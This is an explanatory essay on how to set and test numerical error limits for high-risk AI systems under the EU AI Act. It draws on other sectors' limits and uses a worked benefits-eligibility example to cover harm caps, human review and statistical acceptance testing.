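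Without a confidence bound, even a large sample will pass a system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit about half the time. The EU's specificity rule for standard HIV tests allows 25 false positives among 5,000 donors, so a test with a true false positive rate of exactly 0.5 per cent would pass about 55 per cent of the time. A larger sample narrows the range of true error rates over which chance can decide the result. An HIV test with a true false positive rate of 0.7 per cent would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. The Chinese sample is also reasonably large, since a model with a true rate of 88 per cent would pass about 3 per cent of the time.

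The choice of questions is a more serious weakness. China requires each provider to build its own bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can choose the topics of the other 870 and the difficulty of all 2,000. A risk with only 20 questions will contribute about ten to a sample of 1,000. A model that failed all ten would lose only one percentage point, however dangerous the failures were. Two companies that both report 92 per cent may therefore have models of very different quality.

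### One in a billion flight hours

For large aeroplanes, a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, AMC 25.1309, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) interprets this as an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. US guidance uses the same figure. Less severe failures have looser targets: 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures, 10⁻⁵ for major ones and 10⁻³ for minor ones, such as those that slightly increase the crew's workload.

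The guidance explains where the figure came from:

1. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes occurred about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷.
3. The authorities assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

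The guidance calls the assumption of 100 failures arbitrary. Assuming 1,000 would have made the target 10⁻¹⁰. Even so, the calculation has lasted for decades because it started from a real accident record and gave every manufacturer the same target.

The rules require no test sample, since a billion hours is more than 114,000 years. Engineers calculate the probability from component failure data and the aircraft's design, and the rules separately require that no single failure be catastrophic. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the industry has applied these targets only to hardware. Software has to meet procedural requirements rather than a numerical limit on errors, as it does in cars.

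Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to extend the numerical targets to components that use machine learning. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so losing the warning is a minor failure with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halves this because an average flight encounters two of them, so the component may miss about one sign in 5,000. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and needs a set number of detections to confirm a sign, so developers must derive a separate tolerable miss rate for a single image. According to Pai, existing guidance does not explain how to turn the target per flight hour into a requirement for the model.

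EASA proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and then consulted on them for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal responds to the AI Act, which applies to aircraft indirectly, through aviation law, much as it does to cars. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says more firmly that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". EASA asks for evidence on data, robustness and performance that is clearly linked to the aircraft's safety assessment, but the paper gives no permitted error rate for a model.

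EASA plans on "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and preventing safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A neural network that did not have to meet 10⁻⁹ could enter the cockpit as an assistant, where the targets are closer to Pai's one in 5,000. EASA's limits on AI may loosen. In June 2026 the agency released for comment a further issue of its AI concept paper, which also covers advanced automation, where a system may operate with little or no human intervention. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. Some researchers have proposed error limits derived from 10⁻⁹ for neural networks.

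### Maximum permissible error

The metrology authorities mentioned in Article 15(2) of the AI Act already have a well-tried limit for scales and meters, called the maximum permissible error. This is the largest difference the law allows between an instrument's reading and the true value.

Under Directive 2014/31/EU, an ordinary shop scale marked in steps of 5 grams may be wrong by up to 2.5 grams for loads up to 2.5 kilograms, by 5 grams up to 10 kilograms and by 7.5 grams above that. These limits apply to new scales, and they double for scales in use to allow for wear. An inspector places a calibrated weight on the scale and checks that the error is within the limit. A national institute can trace the weight back to the definition of the kilogram.

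EU rules also prohibit utility meters from exploiting the permitted errors or systematically favouring one party, so a manufacturer cannot build a water meter that always errs slightly in the supplier's favour. A similar rule could stop the benefit system's errors from falling almost entirely on applicants.

A maximum permissible error limits the size of each error, whereas the limits for HIV tests and border checks restrict how often errors occur. It would suit an AI system that estimates a quantity. If the benefit system also calculated payments, a rule could require every payment to be within €5 of the correct amount. An error in a recommendation to grant or refuse has no comparable size, and metrology institutes have no equivalent of a calibrated weight for checking whether a claimant is entitled. They could contribute reference data sets and methods for reporting uncertainty, but somebody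 else would have to establish the right answers.

### When a fixed limit works

The durable limits have four conditions in common, and the Chinese pass rates for chatbots largely lack them:

| | One narrow task | Agreed right answer | Shared test material | Long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV tests | Yes | Yes, after further testing | Partly: the law fixes the mix of specimens | EU limits since 2002 |
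| Border biometrics | Yes | Nearly always | Yes: the system's own records | Public tests of face recognition since 2000 |
| Aircraft hardware | Yes, one failure at a time | Yes | Component failure data | Decades of accident data |
| Shop scales | Yes | Yes | Yes: calibrated weights | Far longer than for any AI system |
| Chatbots in China | No | Often disputed | No: each provider writes its own questions | No |

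A long record shows what good products can achieve, so a regulator can set a limit that is strict but attainable. Shared test material lets it apply the limit equally to everyone. Even when these conditions are met, choosing the number, such as accepting false alarms for 0.5 per cent of donors, is still a judgement about costs and harm.

Diagnostic software for a single disease, such as retinal screening software, comes closest to meeting the conditions of all the uses the AI Act treats as high-risk. A rule setting a minimum sensitivity would also have to specify the reference images and the mix of patients.

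Identifying people by their faces also meets most of the conditions, but only for defined image quality. A limit for border photographs would not be valid for police searches of street footage. Among biometric tasks, a fixed limit is easiest to write for verifying a claimed identity, but the AI Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that do only this, so the task is largely outside Article 15.

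Even a precise public limit on error rates would have an uncertain meaning for many other uses in Annex III, because they lack an agreed right answer. Recruiters can disagree about who was the best candidate, and nobody can observe how the rejected ones would have performed. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Nobody can observe whether people who stay in prison would have reoffended, and arrest records miss crimes that the police never discover. For emotion recognition, experts dispute whether a face reveals what a person feels at all.

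Exam marking falls in between. Examiners can agree on the answer to a multiple-choice question or a short calculation, and exam boards have large stores of marked scripts. Examiners agree less often about essays, so an error limit for essay marking would have to allow for differences between human markers.

The benefit system is more promising than most uses listed in Annex III. Deciding eligibility for one benefit is a narrow task, and written rules determine the right answer in many cases, although officials may have to judge whether two people live as a couple or whether somebody is fit for work. Authorities have years of audits and appeals, but they lack shared test material. A benefits authority could create it by having several experienced caseworkers independently decide a random sample of past applications, then keeping those cases secret from suppliers.

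The authority would not have to wait for the Commission or the standards bodies to choose the limit either, because it is the buyer, as the EU is for its border system. It could write both error limits, the confidence level and the secret test into its call for tenders, and every bidder would have to meet the same figures.

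## Deriving an error limit where no sector rule exists

Companies that make medical devices or cars often choose their own error limits, but their industries already have customary units, comparators and kinds of evidence. The published parts of the draft AI standards provide none of these for the uses in Annex III.

| | Draft AI standards | Medical devices | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number | The provider | Usually the manufacturer, with review by the FDA or a notified body; the EU for some laboratory tests | Usually the manufacturer, with review by an approval authority; ISO 26262 for hardware failures |
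| Unit | The provider chooses | Share of patients with the disease whom the device finds, and share without it whom it clears | Failures or deaths per hour or kilometre |
| Comparator | The provider chooses, but the AI Act refers to the state of the art | Current clinical practice, an earlier device or an agreed performance goal | Existing traffic, or a competent and careful driver |
| Evidence | Tests against criteria set in advance | Clinical studies with independent reference diagnoses | Component failure data, simulation, test drives and monitoring in service |

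The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts about five high-risk fields, including public benefits. It reported that many people in these fields do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

Where no sector rule exists, a provider can derive a limit in two steps. It first decides which error to count and in what unit, then finds a basis for setting how many of those errors are tolerable. The 3 per cent limit assumed so far for the benefit system had no such basis.

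### Choosing the error and its unit

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the evaluation of an AI system into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what score is good enough. A provider that starts with the score, for example by promising 99 per cent accuracy, makes the other three choices without noticing. Their main example is software that detects melanoma, starting with an app whose maker claimed 99.8 per cent accuracy.

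Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, as it is for any rare cancer. If 2 in every 1,000 users have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8 per cent accurate. The headline of the news report behind the example refers more narrowly to accuracy "in ruling out cancer", but that app would score the same on this measure, because 99.8 per cent of the users it clears are healthy.

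The benefit system has the opposite imbalance if most applicants are eligible. Suppose 90 per cent are. A system that grants every application is then 90 per cent accurate. A system that refuses every ineligible applicant but also refuses 5 per cent of eligible ones is 95.5 per cent accurate. The second system looks better, although it wrongly refuses thousands of people and the first wrongly refuses none.

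Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, even when some errors do more harm. A false alarm about a mole leads to an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma can leave a patient untreated. A developer can multiply the penalty for a missed melanoma by a factor that reflects the difference in harm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that choosing any such factor requires the ethically controversial assumption that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

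Combining metrics hides this weighting inside a formula. The F1 score, which combines precision with recall (sensitivity), is the simplest case of the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A higher β gives more weight to recall. Suppose one app has a recall of 95 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent, while a second has a recall of 70 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent. With the usual setting of β = 1, the first scores 0.66 and the second 0.79, so the app that misses 30 per cent of melanomas ranks higher. With β = 2, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.73. The ranking reverses at about β = 1.5, and hardly anyone could explain to a patient why β should be 1.4 rather than 1.6. Setting separate limits on missed melanomas and false alarms requires the same judgement but makes it visible to outsiders.

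The choice of test cases also affects the result. A melanoma data set may contain several photographs of each patient. If the developer splits it by photograph, the same people appear in both the training and test data, and the app may do better in the test than it will on new patients. The provider of the benefit system should likewise keep all of a household's applications in either the training data or the test data, because families often reapply with nearly identical papers.

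The provider must also define the event whose probability it measures. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the same system can seem low-risk per interaction and high-risk over a year. Suppose the benefit system also reviewed every recipient four times a year and wrongly stopped payments to 0.5 per cent of eligible people at each review. If the errors were independent, an eligible person would have about a 2 per cent chance of losing the payment in one year and an 18 per cent chance over ten. A rate per decision is easier to test, but the provider should derive it from the risk that a person can reasonably bear over time.

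For a first application, the most serious error is usually a wrongful refusal, most clearly measured as the share of eligible applicants whom the system would refuse. Suppose the authority receives 100,000 applications a year, 90,000 of them from eligible people. If nobody corrects the system's recommendations, a wrongful-refusal rate of 2 per cent harms 1,800 people a year.

### Matching current human performance

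Caseworkers' own error rate is the most obvious basis for a limit. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) proposes average human accuracy as the minimum for an AI system, unless a more accurate conventional system is already in common use. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, and members including Amazon and Microsoft gave the project support or input. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 1 per cent of eligible applicants, harming 900 people a year, the limit would be 1 per cent. A system with a 2 per cent error rate would double that harm.

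A system could be required to match the average person or the best one, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the system's role. If software replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. Schnurr considers requiring AI to beat humans by a margin to make up for new risks such as opacity, but finds this hard to put into practice because such different risks and benefits do not simply cancel out.

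A human baseline is no use if nobody has measured it properly. Successful appeals are easy to count, but many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. If only a third of the 900 appealed and won, the records would show 300 errors, or 0.33 per cent. To estimate the true rate, the authority would have to take a random sample of past decisions and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the original outcomes.

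The baseline may also be unlawful. Suppose caseworkers have for years refused a benefit to part-time students who are legally entitled to it. Because the caseworkers all agree, their files show no error. An average can also conceal discrimination. If a tenth of eligible applicants are immigrants and caseworkers wrongly refuse 4 per cent of them but only 0.67 per cent of everyone else, the overall rate is still 1 per cent. An authority cannot justify a machine's unequal treatment of applicants by arguing that its staff already discriminated.

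### Capping the total harm

An authority can instead start from the amount of harm it will tolerate. Suppose 1 in 10 people who are wrongly refused fall behind on their rent before the authority corrects the error, and the authority will accept no more than 45 such cases a year. It can then allow 450 wrongful refusals a year. Since 450 is 0.5 per cent of 90,000, the error limit is 0.5 per cent, half the assumed rate for caseworkers.

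The calculation requires the authority to state what it is accepting in terms that claimants can understand. But the limit depends heavily on how often a wrongful refusal leads to rent arrears. If 1 in 5 wrongly refused claimants fell behind on their rent, the same policy would allow 225 wrongful refusals, and the limit would be 0.25 per cent. No calculation can show that 45 families in arrears is tolerable and 60 is not.

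A fixed cap can also become too strict or too lenient when the number of applicants changes. If eligible applications doubled in a recession, a cap of 450 would require an error rate of 0.25 per cent just when the authority was busiest. In a small town with 900 eligible applicants, the same cap would allow the system to refuse half of them. The authority should therefore convert the cap into a rate for a stated number of applicants, and set a maximum rate that applies however many people apply.

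### Weighing the two errors

A cost comparison helps when reducing wrongful refusals increases wrongful grants. Suppose the provider can choose between two decision thresholds:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter on applicants | 1,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| More generous | 450 | 2,000 | 2,450 |

If both errors matter equally, the stricter threshold is slightly better, but the generous one is better if a wrongful refusal counts for more than 1.11 wrongful grants. Officials who disagree about whether the right factor is 2 or 20 can therefore still agree on the threshold. Wrongful grants also do harm, because the authority may later demand the money back from people who have spent it in good faith. The 2,000 wrongful grants amount to 20 per cent of ineligible applicants, and the authority also needs to decide whether it can accept that rate.

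Weighted costs are useful for comparing options, but they cannot show that the best option is good enough. If the only two systems available both wrongly refuse thousands of people, the method still selects the less harmful one.

Expected risk can also understate rare disasters. Gasiola and colleagues define it as the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all harms. Suppose a faulty update has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making the system refuse all 90,000 eligible applicants. This adds only 90 wrongful refusals to the yearly average, a fifth of the cap, although the event would be a national crisis. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor considers how serious a harm would be before considering how likely it is. The provider would then need separate protection against mass refusals, such as a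 limit on how many refusals can take effect in a day.

### Using the state of the art

The AI Act refers to the state of the art, so a provider also has to consider what comparable products achieve. If several suppliers have kept wrongful refusals to 0.8 per cent for years, a new system at 1 per cent is hard to justify, even if it matches the caseworkers' error rate.

Schnurr argues that a single outstanding product should not immediately make every other system unlawful. In this view, a level of accuracy becomes the state of the art only when it has been established for a reasonable period and is no longer exceptional. A less accurate system could still be permissible if it had important benefits that the alternatives lacked and its provider proved that these outweighed the risks. Schnurr wants to protect earlier investments and give competitors time to catch up, but meanwhile applicants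 are harmed by errors that a better product would have avoided.

A provider that sets a limit of 0.8 per cent because competitors achieve it needs to check the market regularly. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that bias nobody can yet eliminate may be tolerable as residual risk, but stops being acceptable once new techniques can virtually remove it.

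The state of the art does not help to set an error limit where no comparable product exists, or where nobody can establish the right answers. It also shows only what error rate is achievable. If every benefit system on the market wrongly refused 2 per cent of eligible applicants, that would not make 1,800 wrongful refusals tolerable.

The most defensible limit is the strictest one that any available basis supports. For the benefit system, the cap gives 0.5 per cent, competitors' products 0.8 per cent and the caseworkers 1 per cent, so the limit should be 0.5 per cent. If no system can meet it, the provider can narrow the intended purpose. For example, the system could recommend only grants and pass every other application to a caseworker without comment. It could then cause wrongful refusals only indirectly, such as if caseworkers treated the missing recommendation as a warning.

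### What human review changes

The limit of 0.5 per cent applies to refusals that take effect. If officials review every recommended refusal first, the limit for the system itself is 0.5 per cent divided by the share of wrongful recommendations they miss.

| Wrongful refusals that reviewers catch | Limit for the system's recommendations | Wrongful refusals that take effect if the system's rate is 2% |
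|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1,800 |
| 25% | 0.67% | 1,350 |
| 50% | 1% | 900 |
| 75% | 2% | 450 |

A system with a rate of 2 per cent therefore needs reviewers who catch three out of four wrongful refusals. If they catch only half, the whole process just matches the 1 per cent assumed for caseworkers. The comparison has to use rates from the same stage of the process, because the caseworkers' rate may already reflect corrections by their supervisors.

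Providers should not assume a high catch rate. Suppose the system correctly refuses 9,000 of the 10,000 ineligible applicants. If it also wrongly refuses 1,800 eligible applicants, 1 in 6 refusals in the reviewers' queue is wrong. If it wrongly refuses only 450, 1 in 21 is wrong, and a reviewer who upheld every refusal without reading it would be right 95 per cent of the time. A more accurate system's errors may be harder to catch, because reviewers see them so rarely.

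The authority can measure the catch rate by giving a random sample of recommended refusals to experienced caseworkers who don't know what the system recommended, and comparing their answers with the reviewers' decisions. Planting obvious mistakes in the queue would be cheaper, but it would probably overstate the catch rate. The system's real mistakes tend to occur in confusing cases, and a reviewer working from the same unclear documents may repeat them. The test should also record how often reviewers overturn correct refusals.

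Schnurr recommends that systems report the uncertainty of each output, which would let the officials who review them spend more time on doubtful cases. Effective review also depends on staffing, which the provider doesn't control. If the provider's error limit depends on reviewers catching half of the mistakes, the instructions for use should state that assumption.

### Can any rate of rights violations be acceptable?

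A limit of 0.5 per cent means planning for up to 450 wrongful refusals a year. Each person wrongly refused had a legal right to the benefit, which makes these errors different from the lost parcels that companies plan for in the same way. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the AI Act's acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, warn that the Act's combination of these two legal traditions can fail if the structural differences between them are ignored.

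Product safety law is largely concerned with harm across all users, while a person who claims that a right was violated asks a court to examine one case, so the two approaches can count harms differently. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as interference with a fundamental right. If a wrongful refusal interferes with such a right, it can be a harm even if the authority corrects it before the rent is due, so a cap based only on rent arrears would leave out some harms.

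A rule that no error rate is acceptable would, if applied consistently, also rule out human caseworkers, since they make mistakes too, and people would receive nothing while the authority looked for a perfect method. Legal systems generally respond to administrative mistakes with appeals, correction and sometimes compensation, and an error limit should work alongside these remedies. The limit determines whether the authority may use the system, but it does not make any individual refusal lawful, so all 450 people keep their full claim to the benefit.

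Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, reach a similar position on robots that continue to learn after release. They argue that a remaining risk must be limited and justified, as well as unavoidable, to be acceptable, and that the assessment must remain open to revision. By this standard, the provider of the benefit system would need to justify the 450 refusals, not just show that it could not eliminate them.

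For some violations, no rate should be acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues argue that interference with the recognised core of a fundamental right always outweighs a system's purpose, and Teichmann expects systematic discrimination to count as an unacceptable residual risk. Both arguments support prohibiting any refusal based on ethnic origin, in addition to the error limit.

Where some rate of error can be permitted, Teichmann interprets Article 9(5) using the principle of proportionality and the rule from workplace safety that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Providers would also have to explain why they stopped reducing the risk. For example, a provider should add a second check of irregular incomes if it cost €500 for each wrongful refusal prevented, but could probably reject a measure that cost €600,000 for each.

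The Act's wording only partly supports this reading. The phrase "technically feasible" in Article 9(5) does not mention cost, but "judged to be acceptable" leaves room for judgement. The Commission's original proposal said "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this was unworkable and favours the European Parliament's amendments, which explicitly mentioned reasonableness. The final text adopted neither version.

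Fraser and Bello y Villarino based their criticism on experience with medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an edition of ISO 14971 that allowed manufacturers to consider costs, and the standard's European edition then excluded economic considerations. The industry group for notified bodies reported that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document. The strict rule made the trade-off between cost and risk harder to see but did not end it, which is a good reason to let providers of AI systems consider costs as long as they do so openly.

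Even an open calculation can trade rights against efficiency in an objectionable way. Suppose the benefit system saves €60 in staff time on each application, or €6 million a year, and a wrongful refusal costs an applicant €3,000 on average. The 1,800 wrongful refusals at a rate of 2 per cent would cost €5.4 million. The system would pass a simple cost-benefit test even though taxpayers would receive the savings and people with very little money would bear the losses.

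Putting a price on rights is difficult. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission, in its impact assessment for the Act, considered effects on fundamental rights impossible to express in money. They also note that an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to another country. But damages compensate for a past violation and do not entitle the state to commit more at the same price. Where prices make no sense, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity. The authority could then rank losing a home as worse than waiting a month for payment without putting the difference in euros.

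*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) treats acceptability as a matter of weighing a system's benefits against its potential harms. This test is easier to defend if it counts only benefits to the people whose rights are at stake. If the benefit system cut the average wait from six weeks to one, the people who gained would mostly be eligible applicants, who also risk being wrongly refused. The authority could reasonably weigh that gain against a small number of wrongful refusals, while leaving out its own savings on staff.

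### Who should choose the figure

Providers have good arguments for choosing the limit themselves. They know best what their systems can achieve, and they often sell the same product to many authorities. If twenty authorities each required a different limit and test, small suppliers might leave the market. Schnurr's two benchmarks (human accuracy and the state of the art) would give providers a common principle to apply to their own products.

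If providers choose the method, they can pick the one that gives the most convenient answer, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For example, a provider could measure errors per interaction instead of per person. It could also collect very little data, observe no serious failures and estimate their probability as zero. Deriving the 0.5 per cent limit for the benefit system requires knowing how many people apply to a particular authority, how many mistakes its reviewers catch, and what happens to families after a refusal. Even an honest provider may not have this information.

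A public body is also better placed to make the value judgement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that decisions about acceptable risk need legitimacy, which requires guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected. Claimants could tell the authority that an unexplained delay causes as much hardship as a refusal, which would change what it counts as an error.

The AI Act seems to leave authorities some room to set their own error limits. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that this duty is only a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more strictly before using it. On this reading, an authority could refuse to use a benefit system with an error rate above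 0.5 per cent, but a member state probably could not ban the sale of all such systems, because providers' duties are fully harmonised across the EU.

However, the authority has its own conflict of interest, because it saves money whenever it refuses an application and may want to cut staff. The body that sets the cap on harm should therefore be independent of the budget the system is meant to protect. A legislature could set the cap, or a ministry could after consulting the public, including claimants' organisations.

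It is probably best to divide the work. The public body would set the tolerable harm and the prohibitions, the authority would supply the number of applicants and the measured catch rate, and the provider would derive the error limit and test the system against it. If the system could not meet 0.5 per cent, the authority would have to decide in public whether to hire more reviewers, use the system only to recommend grants, or ask for a higher cap.

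## Turning an error limit into a pass or fail test

In the running example, the benefit system may wrongly refuse at most 0.5 per cent of eligible applicants. We assume that no official corrects its recommendations, so the limit applies to the system itself. The provider tests the system on 500 past applications from eligible people, and the system refuses two of them. That is 0.4 per cent, which is below the limit, but a system with a true error rate of 1 per cent, twice the limit, would make two or fewer errors in about 12 per cent of such tests.

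### The upper bound has to be below the limit

The provider should compare the limit with the upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate compatible with the test results. For two errors in 500 cases, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.25 per cent, so the system fails any limit below that.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes this rule for AI regulation in general. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs, and an assessor then certifies the system only if the upper bound does not exceed that rate. Anyone can calculate the required sample size in advance, so the provider knows how much evidence it must provide.

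For x errors in n cases, the exact bound (also called the Clopper-Pearson bound) is the value of p that solves:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = 0 to x

The left side is the probability that a system with a true error rate of p makes x or fewer errors. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n, and α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher than this p, the system would make x or fewer errors less than 5 per cent of the time.

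With no errors at all, the equation shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = α. The number of error-free cases needed to support a limit of p is therefore:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

| Error limit | Error-free cases needed at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

The last column uses a shortcut. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p. A limit near 10⁻⁷ therefore requires about 30 million cases. Conversely, a test with no errors in n cases supports an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

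Many evaluations use a normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. This approximation works badly when errors are rare. With no errors, the standard error is zero, so the upper bound is too. With two errors in 1,000 cases, the benefit system passes under the approximate bound of 0.43 per cent but fails under the exact bound of 0.63 per cent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small language model evaluations. With 100 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a better approximation, over the exact method, which tends to give intervals wider than necessary.

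That is sensible advice for comparing models, but a certifier has reason to prefer the exact bound. With a one-sided Wilson bound, the benefit system would pass after 539 error-free cases instead of 598, but a system exactly at the limit would then pass 6.7 per cent of the time, more than the promised 5. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which is far more conservative. It suits the averaged scores in their method because it assumes very little about them, but for right-or-wrong cases it requires a much larger test than necessary. An error-free test against a limit of 0.5 per cent would need 59,915 cases.

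### The risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one

The benefit system passes if it handles 598 eligible cases without a wrongful refusal. A system with a true error rate of 0.25 per cent, half the limit, would pass only about 22 per cent of the time. The test therefore protects applicants well, but it often fails systems that meet the limit.

Every test carries both risks. Applicants bear the risk of certifying a bad system, and the provider bears the risk of having a good one rejected. A test's operating characteristic shows the two together, as the probability of passing at each true error rate:

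| True rate of wrongful refusals | 598 cases, no errors allowed | 2,100 cases, up to 5 errors | 5,096 cases, up to 17 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 22% | 57% | 90% |
| 0.4% | 9% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The largest plan fixes both risks in advance. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 0.25 per cent must have at least a 90 per cent chance. For each permitted number of errors, the provider finds the smallest sample that meets the first condition, then checks whether it also meets the second. Seventeen is the smallest number of errors that meets both conditions. Even under this plan, a system passes only if its observed error rate is no higher than 17 in 5,096, or 0.33 per cent.

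A larger sample does not change the 5 per cent in the table, but it gives good systems a better chance of passing. Under this rule, a provider that tests too little therefore mostly hurts itself, which is a useful incentive to test more. Larger tests take considerable work, however. If 90 per cent of applicants are eligible, the provider needs about 5,660 applications to find 5,096 eligible ones. Two caseworkers spending an hour each on every file would need about 11,300 hours in total, roughly seven years' work for one person. A better system can be certified with a smaller test. With a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would have a 98 per cent chance of passing the 2,100-case test.

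*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) offers a quicker formula for the required sample size, n ≥ (z/d)² × p̂, where p̂ is the observed rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The system passes if its observed rate is below the limit minus d. Setting both p̂ and d to 0.25 per cent gives 1,537 cases and allows three errors. A system with a true rate of 0.25 per cent would pass only about 46 per cent of the time, so the paper also limits the second risk.

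A failed test does not prove that a system is over the limit. Levy and Perl write that a re-test "either confirms or defeats the original certificate", which is too strong. A system with a true rate of 0.25 per cent that passed the 598-case test would fail a repeat of it 78 per cent of the time. An inspector would need at least seven wrongful refusals in 598 cases to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate exceeded 0.5 per cent, so one to six would be inconclusive. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that modify themselves, and it also allows for inconclusive results, such as a large improvement on a small sample. An authority should decide beforehand how to treat an inconclusive result. It could refuse the certificate to a new system but let one already in use continue while the provider tests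 more cases.

### Stopping early

In a sequential test, the assessor evaluates cases one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to pass or fail the system. The standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses. For the benefit system, these could be true error rates of 0.25 and 0.5 per cent. Each wrongful refusal adds ln(0.005/0.0025), or 0.693, to a running score in favour of the higher rate. Each correct recommendation subtracts about 0.0025, so one error cancels out 276 correct results.

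With the same two risks as the largest fixed plan, 5 and 10 per cent, the system passes when the balance falls to ln(0.05/0.90), or −2.89, and fails when it rises to ln(0.95/0.10), or 2.25. A system that makes no errors passes after 1,152 cases. A system that makes four errors in its first 200 cases fails at the fourth. On average, a system with an error rate of 0.25 per cent would need about 3,100 cases to reach a result, and one with a rate of 0.5 per cent about 2,100, compared with 5,096 for the fixed plan.

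The provider must set the boundaries in advance, draw the cases in random order and leave the system unchanged throughout. It also needs the right answer for each case promptly, which is difficult if caseworkers label files in monthly batches. An unlucky run can need more cases than the fixed test, so a practical plan needs a maximum, which the assessor has to include when calculating the risks.

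Even a test that can stop early needs many cases to distinguish two error rates that are close together. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows from one of Wald's identities that the minimum expected sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

### Bayesian acceptance

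A Bayesian test starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the assessor believes about the error rate before seeing the results. The assessor then updates the prior with the results and passes the system if the probability that its true error rate is below the limit is at least, say, 95 per cent. Officials often misread an ordinary confidence level as this probability, so a Bayesian result is easier to explain.

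With a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the benefit system needs 597 error-free cases, one fewer than in the exact test. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 per cent, it needs only about 380. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but choosing one over the other changes the number of cases needed by more than 200.

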